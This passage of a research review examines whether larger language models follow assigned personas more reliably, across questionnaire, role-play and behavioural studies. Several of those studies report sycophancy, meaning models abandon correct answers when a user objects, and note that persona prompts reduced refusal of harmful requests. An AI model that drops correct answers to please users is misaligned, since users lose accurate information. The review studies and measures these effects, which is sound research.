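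PERSIST, the later study, again found that larger models vary less, but it emphasized how much variation remains. It measured variation on individual statements, which is stricter than the 2024 work's variance of whole trait scores, where errors on different statements partly cancel out. A finding from 2024 explains why the studies seem to disagree about conversation history. Including the history increased variation when models answered questions in batches, but reduced it in large models when they answered one question at a time, as they did in PERSIST.

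PERSIST's results for personas are mixed. The Buddhist monk persona gave steadier answers than the assistant, and the schizophrenia persona gave less steady ones. According to the abstract, "misaligned" personas vary significantly more, but the preprint's appendix shows no significant change for the antisocial persona, which fits that description better than the schizophrenia persona does. The preprint also put the remaining standard deviation for models above 400 billion parameters at more than 0.4, while the published version puts it at 0.3.

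### Reversed statements and changed answer options

A model can give steady answers that don't depend on what the statements say. If it answers "yes" to everything, for example, reordering the questions won't change its answers. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, tested for this by reversing the meaning of statements. They took 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 psychological questionnaires and put them to 17 models, all now several generations old. The largest open model had 13 billion parameters.

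Consistency is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer after a change that should make no difference, or the opposite answer after a change that reverses the meaning. Random answers would score about 0.5. The researchers reversed the statement that poor people often lack a competitive drive, for example, by inserting "do not" or by rephrasing it to say that they have one. They also swapped the order of "yes" and "no" and replaced the pair with "true" and "false".

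Most models stayed consistent when the answer options changed, but ten of the 15 in the consistency tests scored close to random or worse on reversed statements. Within each model family, consistency under reversal tended to rise with size, except that BLOOMZ-560M, the smallest in its family, did unexpectedly well. Consistency between "yes or no" and "true or false" did not follow this trend within families, and consistency when the two options swapped order had no clear relation to size. A larger model is more likely to understand that a negation reverses the statement, whereas a preference for the word "yes" over "true" has little to do with understanding. Better understanding may also explain why larger models had more reliable scores in the 18-model study, since that kind of reliability depends on whether answers to different statements about a trait agree.

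Model families still differed a great deal at similar sizes, and Shu and colleagues conclude that reliability does not necessarily correlate with parameter count. Adding any persona to the prompt, even "You are a normal person", lowered consistency under reversal on average. However, an extravert persona made answers about extraversion more consistent, so a persona may make answers more consistent for the trait it describes but less consistent for the others.

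### The same characters in different conversations

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) varied the topic of conversation rather than the questionnaire. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. After a short exchange on an unrelated topic, such as grammar or chess, it answered a questionnaire on ten personal values, including benevolence and power. The researchers then ranked the characters on each value and correlated the rankings between topics. If Gandalf scores higher than Sauron on benevolence after a chat about chess, he should also score higher after a chat about grammar.

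Among 21 models from six families, the steadiest was Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, with a correlation of 0.43 for the Tolkien characters. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 0.28, more than any Llama 2 model, including the 70B versions. Real people's rankings were steadier over years than the models' were after a change of topic, correlating at 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and at 0.66 between 20 and 28.

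Trait scores were steadier in larger Qwen models, but those models had also trained on more data (3 trillion tokens for the largest, against 2.2 trillion for the smallest). The Llama 2 models all trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, and their scores were mostly unsteady at every size. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the amount of data matters more than the number of parameters, but draw no strong conclusion about size. These models are old, and instruction tuning also affects the results, but the differences between families are large.

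The study also shows how noise can hide a link between value scores and behaviour. In one task, the model decided in character how many coins to give a beggar. For Mixtral, the correlation between a character's benevolence score and its donations was below 0.3. But the donations were unsteady, with a correlation of only 0.31 between topics. If the reliability is 0.43 for the scores and 0.31 for the donations, even a perfect link would give an observed correlation of only √(0.43 × 0.31), or about 0.37. An observed 0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.8. The estimate is rough because 0.43 is an average over all ten values, and because the researchers paired scores and donations by topic, so the two may share some noise. Still, the low correlation is only weak evidence that the model's characters ignore their values when they act.

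### Which noise size reduces

Larger model size most reduces the noise that comes from misunderstanding a statement or being influenced by earlier answers. It reduces variation from new wordings less, and there is no good evidence that it reduces variation from changed answer labels or conversation topics. Reasoning can add variation in large models too. A model's questionnaire scores can also stay steady while its persona drifts in a long conversation. In *Stable Personas* (2026), self-reports barely changed while observers saw strong personas fade.

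A researcher can remove the noise from question order by asking each question in a new conversation, or average it out over many orders, so a small model is at less of a disadvantage in a well-designed questionnaire study. Users of a deployed model phrase their requests in many different ways and usually see only one answer to each. The evidence that size helps is weaker for noise from these sources, so it is less clear how much users gain from a larger model.

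## Studies of generated text and role play

A prompt that changes a large model's questionnaire answers also changes its writing. Serapio-García and colleagues tested this by having models write social media posts in character, using the same kind of prompts as in the questionnaire experiment, 2,250 per model. A separate tool estimated the Big Five traits from the posts. On average, the questionnaire scores correlated with the tool's estimates at 0.67. The rank correlations between the prompted trait level and the tool's estimates ranged from 0.68 to 0.82.

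This is good evidence that the prompt works on text, but weaker evidence that the self-report predicts the text. The prompt influences both, so they would correlate even if nothing else connected them. In that case, one would expect roughly:

correlation of self-report and text = correlation of level and self-report × correlation of level and text

For Flan-PaLM 540B, the rank correlation between prompted trait level and questionnaire score averaged 0.96. Multiplying this by 0.75, the middle of the range for the correlation between prompted level and text, gives 0.72, slightly more than the observed average correlation between questionnaire score and text. The prompt alone could therefore account for all of that correlation, and someone who already knew the prompted level might learn nothing more about the posts from the questionnaire score.

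The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of size, because the researchers tested only the largest model in each family. A small model might write posts that show its trait just as clearly, or it might only repeat the adjectives in its prompt.

### Characters from novels at three sizes

*Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on CharacterEval, a benchmark of 1,785 dialogues involving 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts. The model writes what the character says next, and a reward model, trained to score text, rates the result.

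Two of its scores concern persona. "Persona behaviour" covers the actions, expressions and tones that the model describes in brackets, such as "(sighs)". "Persona utterance" covers whether the way of speaking suits the character. The simple prompt in the table uses a single adjective, while the full profile gives details such as the character's background and relationships.

| Model | Behaviour, simple prompt | Behaviour, full profile | Utterance, simple prompt | Utterance, full profile |
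|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.96 | 2.77 | 2.83 | 3.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.09 | 3.03 | 2.38 | 2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.60 | 3.33 | 3.42 | 3.12 |

With the full profile, the behaviour score rises steadily with model size, but the utterance score is about the same at 3 and 14 billion parameters and slightly lower in between. On this evidence, larger Qwen models are better at describing what a character does but no better at talking like the character. However, the behaviour score still measures text. A model that writes "(slams the table)" describes an action without having to choose between options that have consequences.

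The scores themselves may be unreliable. The 14B model did better on both measures when given one adjective than when given a full profile, which is odd for a test of how well a model follows a profile. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored only 1.93 on behaviour with the full profile, well below Qwen2.5 3B. It may have written fewer or less suitable stage directions, but it seems unlikely that it understood the characters less well.

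Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to improve role play without further training. For each line of the profile, they measured how much less probable the model's own response became when that line was missing from the prompt. They then shifted the probabilities of the next words towards the two lines that mattered most in the current scene. They report that larger models gain more from this, and the 14B model gained the most over the full profile (0.43 points on the average of five scores, against 0.18 for the 3B model). But the 7B model gained only 0.02, so the gain does not rise steadily with size.

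Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B also answered open-ended questions about each Big Five trait, and GPT-4o rated how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 1 to 5. With a detailed persona prompt, both models scored above 4.8 for agreeableness. For neuroticism, Llama scored 4.19 and Qwen only 3.45, although they are nearly the same size. As with the questionnaires, neuroticism was the hardest trait to induce, and the model family made a considerable difference.

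### A hundred rounds in character

All of these tests cover a single post or reply, but a model playing a tutor or a practice customer has to stay in character for much longer. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models did this over more than 100 rounds, each made up of one user message and one response. The models were Gemma 3 4B and 27B, Qwen3 4B and 30B, Llama-Nemotron 8B and 49B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size is undisclosed.

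Each model played eight fictional characters, including the boastful hunter Gaston, the office manager Michael Scott and the spaceship computer HAL 9000. It also held the same conversations with no persona, as a baseline. In the persona-directed dialogues, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In the goal-oriented dialogues, the user repeated requests from real users, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers generated every dialogue twice, with the questions in a different order each time.

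Running a new conversation for every test question would have cost too much, so the researchers cut each finished dialogue at ten points, from no dialogue up to the full length, and asked every test question after each excerpt. For example, HAL 9000 might answer the same question with no history, after about 11 rounds, and after 102. The questions and the persona prompt stay the same, so any change in the answers comes from the conversation in between.

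A judge model rated every response in the dialogues from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, on style, and on whether the model avoided out-of-character remarks such as calling itself a language model. The researchers also interviewed the characters with open questions based on the Big Five Inventory and measured how far their answers placed them from the character's known profile. For questions specific to a character, the judge compared the answer with a reference answer and chose the better one.

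Fidelity fell on all of these measures. In the goal-oriented dialogues, responses were significantly worse by about round 7 and did not recover. In the interviews, the drop was significant only in the last rounds, presumably because the questions kept referring to the model's character. Performance on character-specific questions fell in both kinds of dialogue.

The models mostly drifted back towards their default behaviour. Their Big Five profiles moved away from the character's and towards the profile they had with no persona. The researchers also searched for groups of words that distinguished persona responses from default ones, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston and "As an AI" for the default. They found 41 per cent fewer such patterns by the end of the dialogues (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 46). Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first answered a question about how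 to kill someone painfully, but refused to answer it after 102 rounds.

None of the dialogues exceeded the models' maximum input length, so the persona prompt was still in the input at the end. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the prompt's effect. The two kinds of dialogue still differed at the same number of tokens, so length is not the whole explanation.

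### Whether larger models fade less

Within families, the larger model tended to lose less fidelity between the first round and the last, though even the largest models lost a significant amount. To estimate the effect of size, the researchers fitted this regression separately for each measure:

change from first to last round = a + b × size step + an adjustment for each combination of persona and model family

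The study coded model size as three levels: the smaller model of each family, the larger model of each family, and Gemini. The coefficient b is the average difference between one level and the next, and it appears to be in percentage points.

| Measure | Overall change during the dialogue | b | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity ratings of the dialogue | Fell | 13.76 | 5.37 to 22.15 |
| Distance from the character's Big Five profile | Rose | −4.61 | −8.56 to −0.65 |
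| Character-specific questions | Fell | 17.90 | 12.86 to 22.95 |
| General instructions | Rose | −4.20 | −7.70 to −0.72 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | No clear trend | 0.98 | −0.13 to 2.09 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Rose | −8.75 | −13.57 to −3.93 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Depended on the dialogue type | −2.73 | −7.54 to 2.08 |

Where the interval excludes zero, b has the opposite sign to the overall change, so larger models changed less. On character-specific questions, for example, each step up in size reduced the loss of fidelity by about 18 points. If small models start out less in character, they have less fidelity to lose, so their weaker start could not explain why they lost more and would make the advantage of size harder to see.

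Larger models may have changed less on harmful requests only because they started closer to their default refusal rate. With a persona, the models at first refused fewer of these requests than they did by default, and the difference was smaller in larger models.

These are the most direct results on size and role play, and they are evidence against the idea that larger models hold more firmly to the assistant character. If that idea were right, we would expect larger models to return to that character sooner during role play. But the regression gives only a rough estimate of the effect of size, for several reasons.

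Gemini is the only model at the third step, and it differs from the others in training as well as (presumably) size. In an ordinary regression on seven models with this coding, the slope would be:

b = 0.375 × Gemini's result + 0.25 × average of the three larger models − 0.625 × average of the three smaller models

Gemini would therefore have more influence than the three larger open models combined. Adjusting for persona and family reduces that influence by an amount that depends on how much the families differ. The reported coefficients don't show how much of the effect would remain without Gemini.

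Even within families, only the Gemma pair is a reasonably straightforward comparison of a small and a large model. The larger Qwen model is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, judging by its full name, Qwen3-30B-A3B. By that count it is smaller than the 4B model it is compared with. The two Nemotron models derive from different versions of Llama, 3.1 and 3.3. The narrow intervals also don't make up for having only three pairs.

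### Self-reports that hold while the text fades

Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured personality through the characters' free answers. *Stable Personas* compares models' questionnaire answers with outside ratings of their text. Its personas had high, moderate or low levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms, and a fourth condition had no persona. Seven models talked about their working day for 18 turns with a partner that asked neutral questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, each model rated itself on a 12-item ADHD scale, and three language models filled in the observer's version based on the conversation so far. Scores run from 0 to 36.

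| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 to turn 18 | Observer rating, turn 6 to turn 18 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 to 28.4 | 17.5 to 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 to 16.8 | 13.2 to 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 to 15.3 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

For the high persona, the observer rating fell by a fifth over 12 turns while the self-report stayed the same, most likely because a model can answer the questionnaire from the persona description, which is still in its input, even when little of the persona remains in its conversation. The two measures also differed widely when the models had no persona. Their self-reports indicated moderate symptoms, but the observers found almost none in what they wrote.

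The fading is less certain. Later turns may have offered fewer occasions to show symptoms, and the raters may have averaged over more and more text. Agreement among the raters also fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Five psychologists checked the ratings of 20 short narratives and agreed with them closely, but the narratives came from a separate experiment without long conversations, so the check doesn't cover the later turns.

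In the study, the observer rating for the high persona fell by 5.5 points in GPT 5.1, 4.8 in Llama 3.3 70B, 4.4 in GPT OSS 120B and 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These differences can't be attributed to size, because the study doesn't compare different sizes within a model family and the sizes of GPT 5.1 and Claude are undisclosed. The rating also fell more when the prompt described the persona in prose (4.0 points) than when it gave the same characteristics as ratings on a scale (2.7 points).

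### Counting features of style

Researchers can avoid judges by counting features of the text. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Back in Style* with simulated customers, which companies use to test their customer-service agents. They described each of eight customer types, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, in two ways. One description used adjectives and example phrases. The other set a level, from none to high, for eight features including hedging, politeness, filler words, capitals and message length, and added rules against sounding like an assistant.

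They then counted how often each feature occurred and compared the order of the customers with the order the description called for. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of customers:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

The version they used also corrects for ties. It equals 1 if the order is fully right, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed. The table shows the average over features and over five customer-service agents.

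| Model | Adjectives | Set levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low reasoning | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The Google models barely changed with either description, while all the others followed the set levels fairly well. Konnelly and colleagues conclude that a model's family, with its particular preference training, predicts the effect better than its capability does. Among the Claude models, Haiku, the least capable, followed the set levels nearly as well as Opus and better than Sonnet. *PersonaGym* (2024), a benchmark, had already reported that larger models are not necessarily better at playing personas. None of this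 isolates the effect of size, since Anthropic doesn't disclose its models' parameter counts. Still, a buyer can't assume that the most capable model will make the best simulated customer.

The τ of zero for the Google models is surprisingly extreme. It means that the frustrated complainer used no more capitals, and the anxious inquirer no more hedges, than expected if the model had not been given the description. Yet related Google models took on personas readily in the other studies. In *Stable Personas*, observers gave Gemini 3 Pro the highest ratings of any model for the high ADHD persona in single narratives, and in the work of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash's output contained words that marked it as Gaston. The newer Google models may have become harder to steer, or the task of booking an appointment may have overridden the persona. A technical fault that kept the description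 from reaching the models could also explain the result. It seems unwise to conclude from this one pilot study that the Gemini family can't maintain a style.

For the other models, the gains were largest on features that an assistant normally leaves out, such as capitals and internet acronyms. Given only adjectives, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 even used capitals in the opposite pattern to the one intended. Politeness hardly changed, because the default voice is already polite. Removing the rules against sounding like an assistant lowered GPT-5 mini's τ from 0.62 to 0.49 in the conversations compared, still well above the 0.18 it reached with adjectives. A model's default character thus limits how much its style changes, but more explicit instructions can overcome much of that limit.

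### Whether style counts as behaviour

Style counts as behaviour when the user wants the text itself, as with a simulated customer or a game character. A simulated customer who never hedges or complains is no use for testing how an agent handles nervous or angry people, however it answers a personality questionnaire. For these uses, there is reasonable evidence that larger models are somewhat better at matching the style of an assigned personality, at least in long conversations.

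In other uses, a persona must affect more than style. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a Socratic tutor, who should ask questions rather than give answers. A model could keep the tutor's patient tone and still give the student the solution. Giving the solution instead of asking a question is a choice that a judge who rates only tone would miss.

A model's tone can differ from its decision, as one question used by Liu and colleagues shows. The respondent has one dollar left and needs it for the bus home, but a friend could really use it. Given an ordinary prompt for high agreeableness, a model wrote about valuing harmony and cooperation, then kept the dollar. When the researchers used their method for strengthening the persona, the model gave the dollar away. This is a single example, and keeping one's bus fare is not disagreeable, but the first answer sounds at least as agreeable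 as the second until the model states its decision. A single rating of "agreeableness" combines tone and decision, so a model can raise its score a good deal through tone alone.

A model can take the tone of its text straight from the adjectives in the prompt, as it can with questionnaire answers. Evidence that larger models express a trait better in writing therefore doesn't show that they also follow it better when making choices.

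### What automatic judges reward

Most of these studies use a language model to judge the text, and such judges recognise characters less accurately than people do. In a test cited by Konnelly and colleagues, the best judge identified which role was speaking with about 69 per cent accuracy, against about 91 per cent for people. A judge that can't tell who is speaking may rely on obvious signs, such as a catchphrase or an exaggerated manner. Several character descriptions in *Persistent Personas?* included a catchphrase ("No one fights like Gaston"), so a fluent caricature could score well even if it captured little else of the character.

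A judge's reliability depends on what it has to decide. One of the researchers on *Persistent Personas?* rated 250 items by hand and compared the ratings with the judge's. For some measures, the paper reports Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.96 for whether the model had refused a request, 0.44 for which answer to a character-specific question was better, and only 0.12 for the same choice on general instructions, where both answers were often equally good. On the 1-to-5 fidelity ratings, the judge and the researcher gave the same score 64 per cent of the time and were within one point 94 per cent of the time. The largest size coefficient, 17.90, is for a measure on which the judge agreed only moderately with the researcher.

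Counting does not require a judge but has a similar weakness. Konnelly and colleagues found that models met their targets in formulaic ways, repeating "Thank you so much!" to show politeness and predictably starting sentences with "um" to show hesitation. A simulated customer that talks this way gets a high τ but would not pass for a real one.

Larger models generally write better, so a judge that prefers fluent text will give them higher marks for fidelity even when they follow their personas no better than smaller models do. The CharacterEval scores are open to this bias because they compare the levels that different models reach. Luz de Araujo and colleagues mainly compare the first and last rounds of the same model, so a constant preference for that model's prose would cancel out. Their finding that personas fade less in larger models is therefore more trustworthy than a simple ranking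 of models by how well they play a part.

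## Behavioural experiments: choices, games and agent tasks

Behavioural experiments score only the model's decisions, such as how many cards it turns over or whether it keeps its answer when a user objects, and ignore how it writes. They give the most direct evidence on whether larger models act on the traits in their prompts, but few test two sizes of the same model.

### Five measures, twelve models

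Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models on five measures of behaviour. Six are small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The six large ones are Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation (controlling impulses and working towards goals), and did the behavioural tasks separately.

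The card task measures risk-taking, and the moral dilemmas measure sycophancy. To test for social bias, the researchers have the model sort words such as "peace" and "hostile" between two groups, for example Black and White, and count a lopsided sorting as bias. To test honesty, they have the model answer a factual question in one word and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Half of these questions contain invented names. The researchers compare confidence with accuracy to measure overconfidence. They then show the model its own answer, ask for its confidence again, and measure how much the two ratings differ.

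Research on people gave a clear expected direction for 28 of the 30 trait-measure pairs. For example, conscientious people take fewer risks, and agreeable people conform more.

### Default self-reports and choices

In one part of the study, models without a persona each completed the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, with three neutral system prompts (standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant"), three temperatures and three repeats. In the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 43 to 50 per cent of the associations had the same direction as in people, which is about chance. The share was 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B, the only one of the three clearly above chance.

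Qwen3 235B's result of 82 per cent, or 23 associations out of 28, is hard to attribute to luck. Independent coin tosses would do that well only about once in 2,000 attempts. The associations within a model are not fully independent, but the researchers' interval allowed for that and still excluded 50 per cent. Qwen3's training may matter more than its size, however, because it is newer than Llama 3.1 405B, whose result was compatible with chance even though it has more parameters and many more active ones.

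The scores for single models have a more basic problem. Without a persona, a model's self-report varied between runs only because of the neutral prompts, the temperature and chance. Chance variation on a questionnaire can't predict chance variation in a task done in another conversation. The regressions also adjusted for prompt and temperature, which removed some of the variation that the questionnaire and the task could have shared. A model that had a very stable personality and always acted on it could therefore still score about 50 per cent, so the low figures for small models are weak evidence that their behaviour departs from their self-reports.

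Regressions that pool several models cover larger differences in personality. Among the published coefficients, 14 of 28 have the same sign as in people for the six small models, and 19 of 26 do for the six large ones, leaving out two that round to zero. The two groups differ most on agreeableness and sycophancy. More agreeable self-reports went with less sycophancy in the small models (a coefficient of −10.46) but with more in the large ones (+6.61), which matches the human pattern. But these coefficients probably reflect differences between models as much as differences within them, and six models per group is very few. If the most agreeable large model had also been trained in a way that made it sycophantic, the coefficient would be positive even though neither trait caused the other.

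About 24 per cent of all the trait–task associations were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent, so some of the associations are probably real. Of the significant ones, 52 per cent went in the same direction as in research on people, and the rest went in the opposite direction.

### Adding a persona

In the other part of the study, Han and colleagues gave the same 12 models either an agreeable persona or a self-controlled one. They used three prompt styles from earlier research, each with three sets of keywords. One prompt reads "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They then tested how well a score reveals whether the prompt contained a persona:

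log odds of a persona = a + β × standardised score + adjustments for model, prompt and temperature

A rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds by e^β. For self-reported agreeableness, β was about 3.6 to 4.4 depending on the prompt style, so the odds rose 37- to 81-fold. For sycophancy, β was −0.05 to 0.32, which multiplied the odds by 0.95 to 1.4. For the self-controlled persona, β was also much higher for self-reported self-regulation (2.2 to 2.9) than for the number of cards turned over (−0.14 to 0.20). The self-report regressions included all six trait scores and the behaviour regressions only one, so the coefficients aren't strictly comparable, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

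Han and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the abstract of their ICML 2026 version, writing that personas have "little or inconsistent effect on actual behavior". This does not show whether size matters, because the analysis pools the 12 models and the paper does not break down the persona results by size. An average near zero could mean that no model changed its behaviour, or that large models became more sycophantic and small ones less so. The pooled associations for default self-reports give some reason to suspect the second.

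The experiment also tested only one end of each trait, and the already agreeable default may have left little to change.

### Both ends of the trait

Fitz and colleagues prompted five models for both extremes with the adjective lists from the 18-model study. In their sycophancy test, the model answers a factual multiple-choice question, the user rejects the answer, and the researchers record how often the model changes it. The table compares this rate with self-rated agreeableness on the IPIP-NEO.

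| Model | Self-rating, low to high prompt | Changed answer, low prompt | Changed answer, no persona | Changed answer, high prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.47 to 4.78 | 58.1% | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.33 to 4.97 | 6.4% | 79.2% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.00 to 4.88 | 23.9% | 62.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23 to 4.72 | 13.2% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 to 4.92 | 1.6% | 9.5% | 16.0% |

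(The self-ratings for Llama 4 Maverick come from the paper's effect sizes, because its table of raw scores for that model repeats the figures for Llama 3 70B.)

The high prompt alone had little effect. In three of the five models, an extremely agreeable persona changed its answer no more often than the default assistant did. The low prompt reduced sycophancy in every model, and the difference between the two extremes ranged from 14 to 86 percentage points. *The Personality Illusion*, which found that personas barely affect sycophancy, had no low prompt. That probably explains a good part of its weak effect, although the tasks also differ, since one study used moral dilemmas and the other factual questions.

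Llama 3 8B and 70B provide the clearest comparison of sizes in any of these experiments. Their self-ratings moved by nearly the same amount, 3.3 points in the 8B model and 3.6 in the 70B, but the share of changed answers moved by 33 points in the 8B model and 86 in the 70B. Each point of change in self-rating therefore went with about 10 points of change in behaviour in the smaller model and 24 in the larger one. Most of the difference between the two models would not have shown up in a questionnaire.

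The larger model's response was also more specific to the trait. When the prompt called for low rather than high agreeableness, Llama 3 8B lost 9 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the 70B model lost only 2. Disagreeableness should not affect knowledge, so some of what looks like a trait effect in the small model may be a general disruption of its answers by a long and hostile prompt. On questions of everyday morality, the large model's accuracy fell from 69 to 38 per cent and the small one's from 60 to 43. These questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The large model's lower score suggests that it often chose the wrong answer to fit an immoral character.

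This evidence comes from only one pair of models, with one wording of the agreeableness prompt and no repeated runs. Results across model families are much less consistent. The low and high prompts for conscientiousness moved self-ratings by 3.5 to 4.0 points in all five models, but their effect on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, varied widely. Accuracy was lower under the low prompt than under the high prompt by 39 points in GPT-4.1, 29 in Llama 3 70B, 10 in Llama 4 Maverick, 4 in DeepSeek-V3 and 1 in Llama 3 8B. (The paper's text reports losses of 20 to 40 points on safety tasks for all three models it discusses, but its table shows smaller ones for Maverick.) DeepSeek-V3's accuracy changed little despite the large shift in its self-ratings, although it has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and scored higher on MMLU than either Llama 3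 model.

Fitz and colleagues conclude that personality affects safety scores largely independently of model scale, but also that more capable models respond more strongly because they are better actors. These conclusions are in tension. The results for DeepSeek-V3 fit the first, and those for the Llama 3 pair fit the second. If both patterns hold, size may help within a model family, while differences in training matter more than size between families.

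The adjectives in a prompt can matter more than the trait it is meant to set. In GPT-4.1, the conscientiousness prompts affected sycophancy most. The model changed its answer 3.3 per cent of the time when prompted to be extremely conscientious and 98.8 per cent of the time when prompted to be extremely unconscientious. The unconscientious prompt begins with "I'm extremely unsure", and such a character would back down when a user objects. GPT-4.1 followed the description very closely, but a researcher who tested only agreeableness would have rated its behaviour as hard to change.

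### Two classic experiments

Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, used two experiments that psychologists have already linked to personality in people. In the Ultimatum Game, one player divides 10 dollars and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. The model played the second player at nine levels of agreeableness or openness, 50 times for each level and offer. To separate the effect of the trait from that of the offer, the researchers fitted:

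acceptance = Θ for the trait level + Θ for offers × size of offer + constant

The equation has a separate Θ for each of the nine levels, so the steps between levels don't have to be equal or even in the right order. If a trait gives fine control over behaviour, Θ should rise or fall steadily from level 1 to level 9.

In people, agreeableness and openness both go with accepting unfair offers. The seven models became more likely to accept them as agreeableness rose, but less likely as openness rose. Every model except GPT-4 also had at least one reversal in the trend for each trait. GPT-4o mini reversed between levels 5 and 7 of agreeableness, and the larger GPT-4o also reversed, between levels 1 and 2 of openness. All the models had followed the prompted levels consistently on the IPIP questionnaire, so the reversals arose when the models moved from the description to a choice.

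The second experiment was Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. A "teacher" is told to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, and at 315 volts the learner pounds on the wall and stops responding. The model continued a story about the teacher, and another prompt was used to classify whether the teacher had obeyed, hesitated or stopped. The table shows the average shock level at which the teacher stopped, over 50 runs.

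| Model | Least agreeable | No persona | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

Agreeable people gave stronger shocks in the human study that Zakazov and colleagues use for comparison, but agreeable models gave weaker ones. When GPT-4o played the teacher with an extremely agreeable persona, it always withdrew before the learner pounded on the wall. Conscientiousness is also associated with stronger shocks in people, but conscientious models did not differ significantly from models with no persona. Across the four combinations of trait and experiment, the models went against the human trend in two, showed no clear effect in one and matched the human trend in one.

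Comparing each extreme with the default may again have hidden an effect. Llama 3.3 70B withdrew at level 19.1 when unconscientious and at 25.3 when conscientious. Based on the published standard deviations, that difference is about 2.2 standard errors, and it is in the same direction as in humans. One such result among three models is not strong evidence of an effect, but "no effect" would also be too strong a conclusion.

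These experiments don't show whether larger models follow an assigned personality more closely, because the smaller models could not do the tasks reliably. GPT-3.5 could not keep to the story, and GPT-4o mini gave inconsistent verdicts as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also inconsistent as the judge, so the failures weren't confined to small models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was much more sensitive to the agreeable persona than the May 2024 version. Zakazov and colleagues attribute this difference to post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text.

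### What the model would have done anyway

A model that acts cautiously while playing a cautious character may be following the persona or doing what it always does. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two for each decision. They took 40 recent or unpublished stories that the models could not recognise, stopped each one somewhat past the middle, and let a model play all the main characters from there. In one story, a shopkeeper's daughter wants to restore the water supply of a town that has pumped its lake dry.

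At each decision, a judge model placed the character's action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose or cross a line (by force, threat, theft or deception). From the persona and the situation alone, it also decided which one or two steps would suit the character. Finally, the actor model made the same decision again without its persona, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories and the story so far. The gain from the persona is then:

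gain = share of actions that suit the persona − share of default actions that suit it

Subtracting the second term matters because it can account for all of a high share in the first. The table covers 2,824 decisions by characters whose personas had remained recognisable in interviews during the story. The gains are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Action suits persona | Default action suits persona | Gain (points) | Persona changed the action to one that suits it |
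|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 74% | 12 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 73% | 10 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 81% | 2 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 74% | 12 | 18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 72% | 8 | 16% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 74% | 10 | 16% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash scores as well as Claude Sonnet 5 on adherence, but it would have taken almost all of its suitable actions without the persona. Gemini's default behaviour left room for improvement in 19 per cent of decisions, compared with 27 per cent for Claude. Even in those decisions, Gemini followed the persona only 36 per cent of the time, while the other five models did so 54 to 68 per cent of the time. This makes it somewhat more plausible that newer Gemini models are hard to steer, as the simulated-customer experiment suggested.

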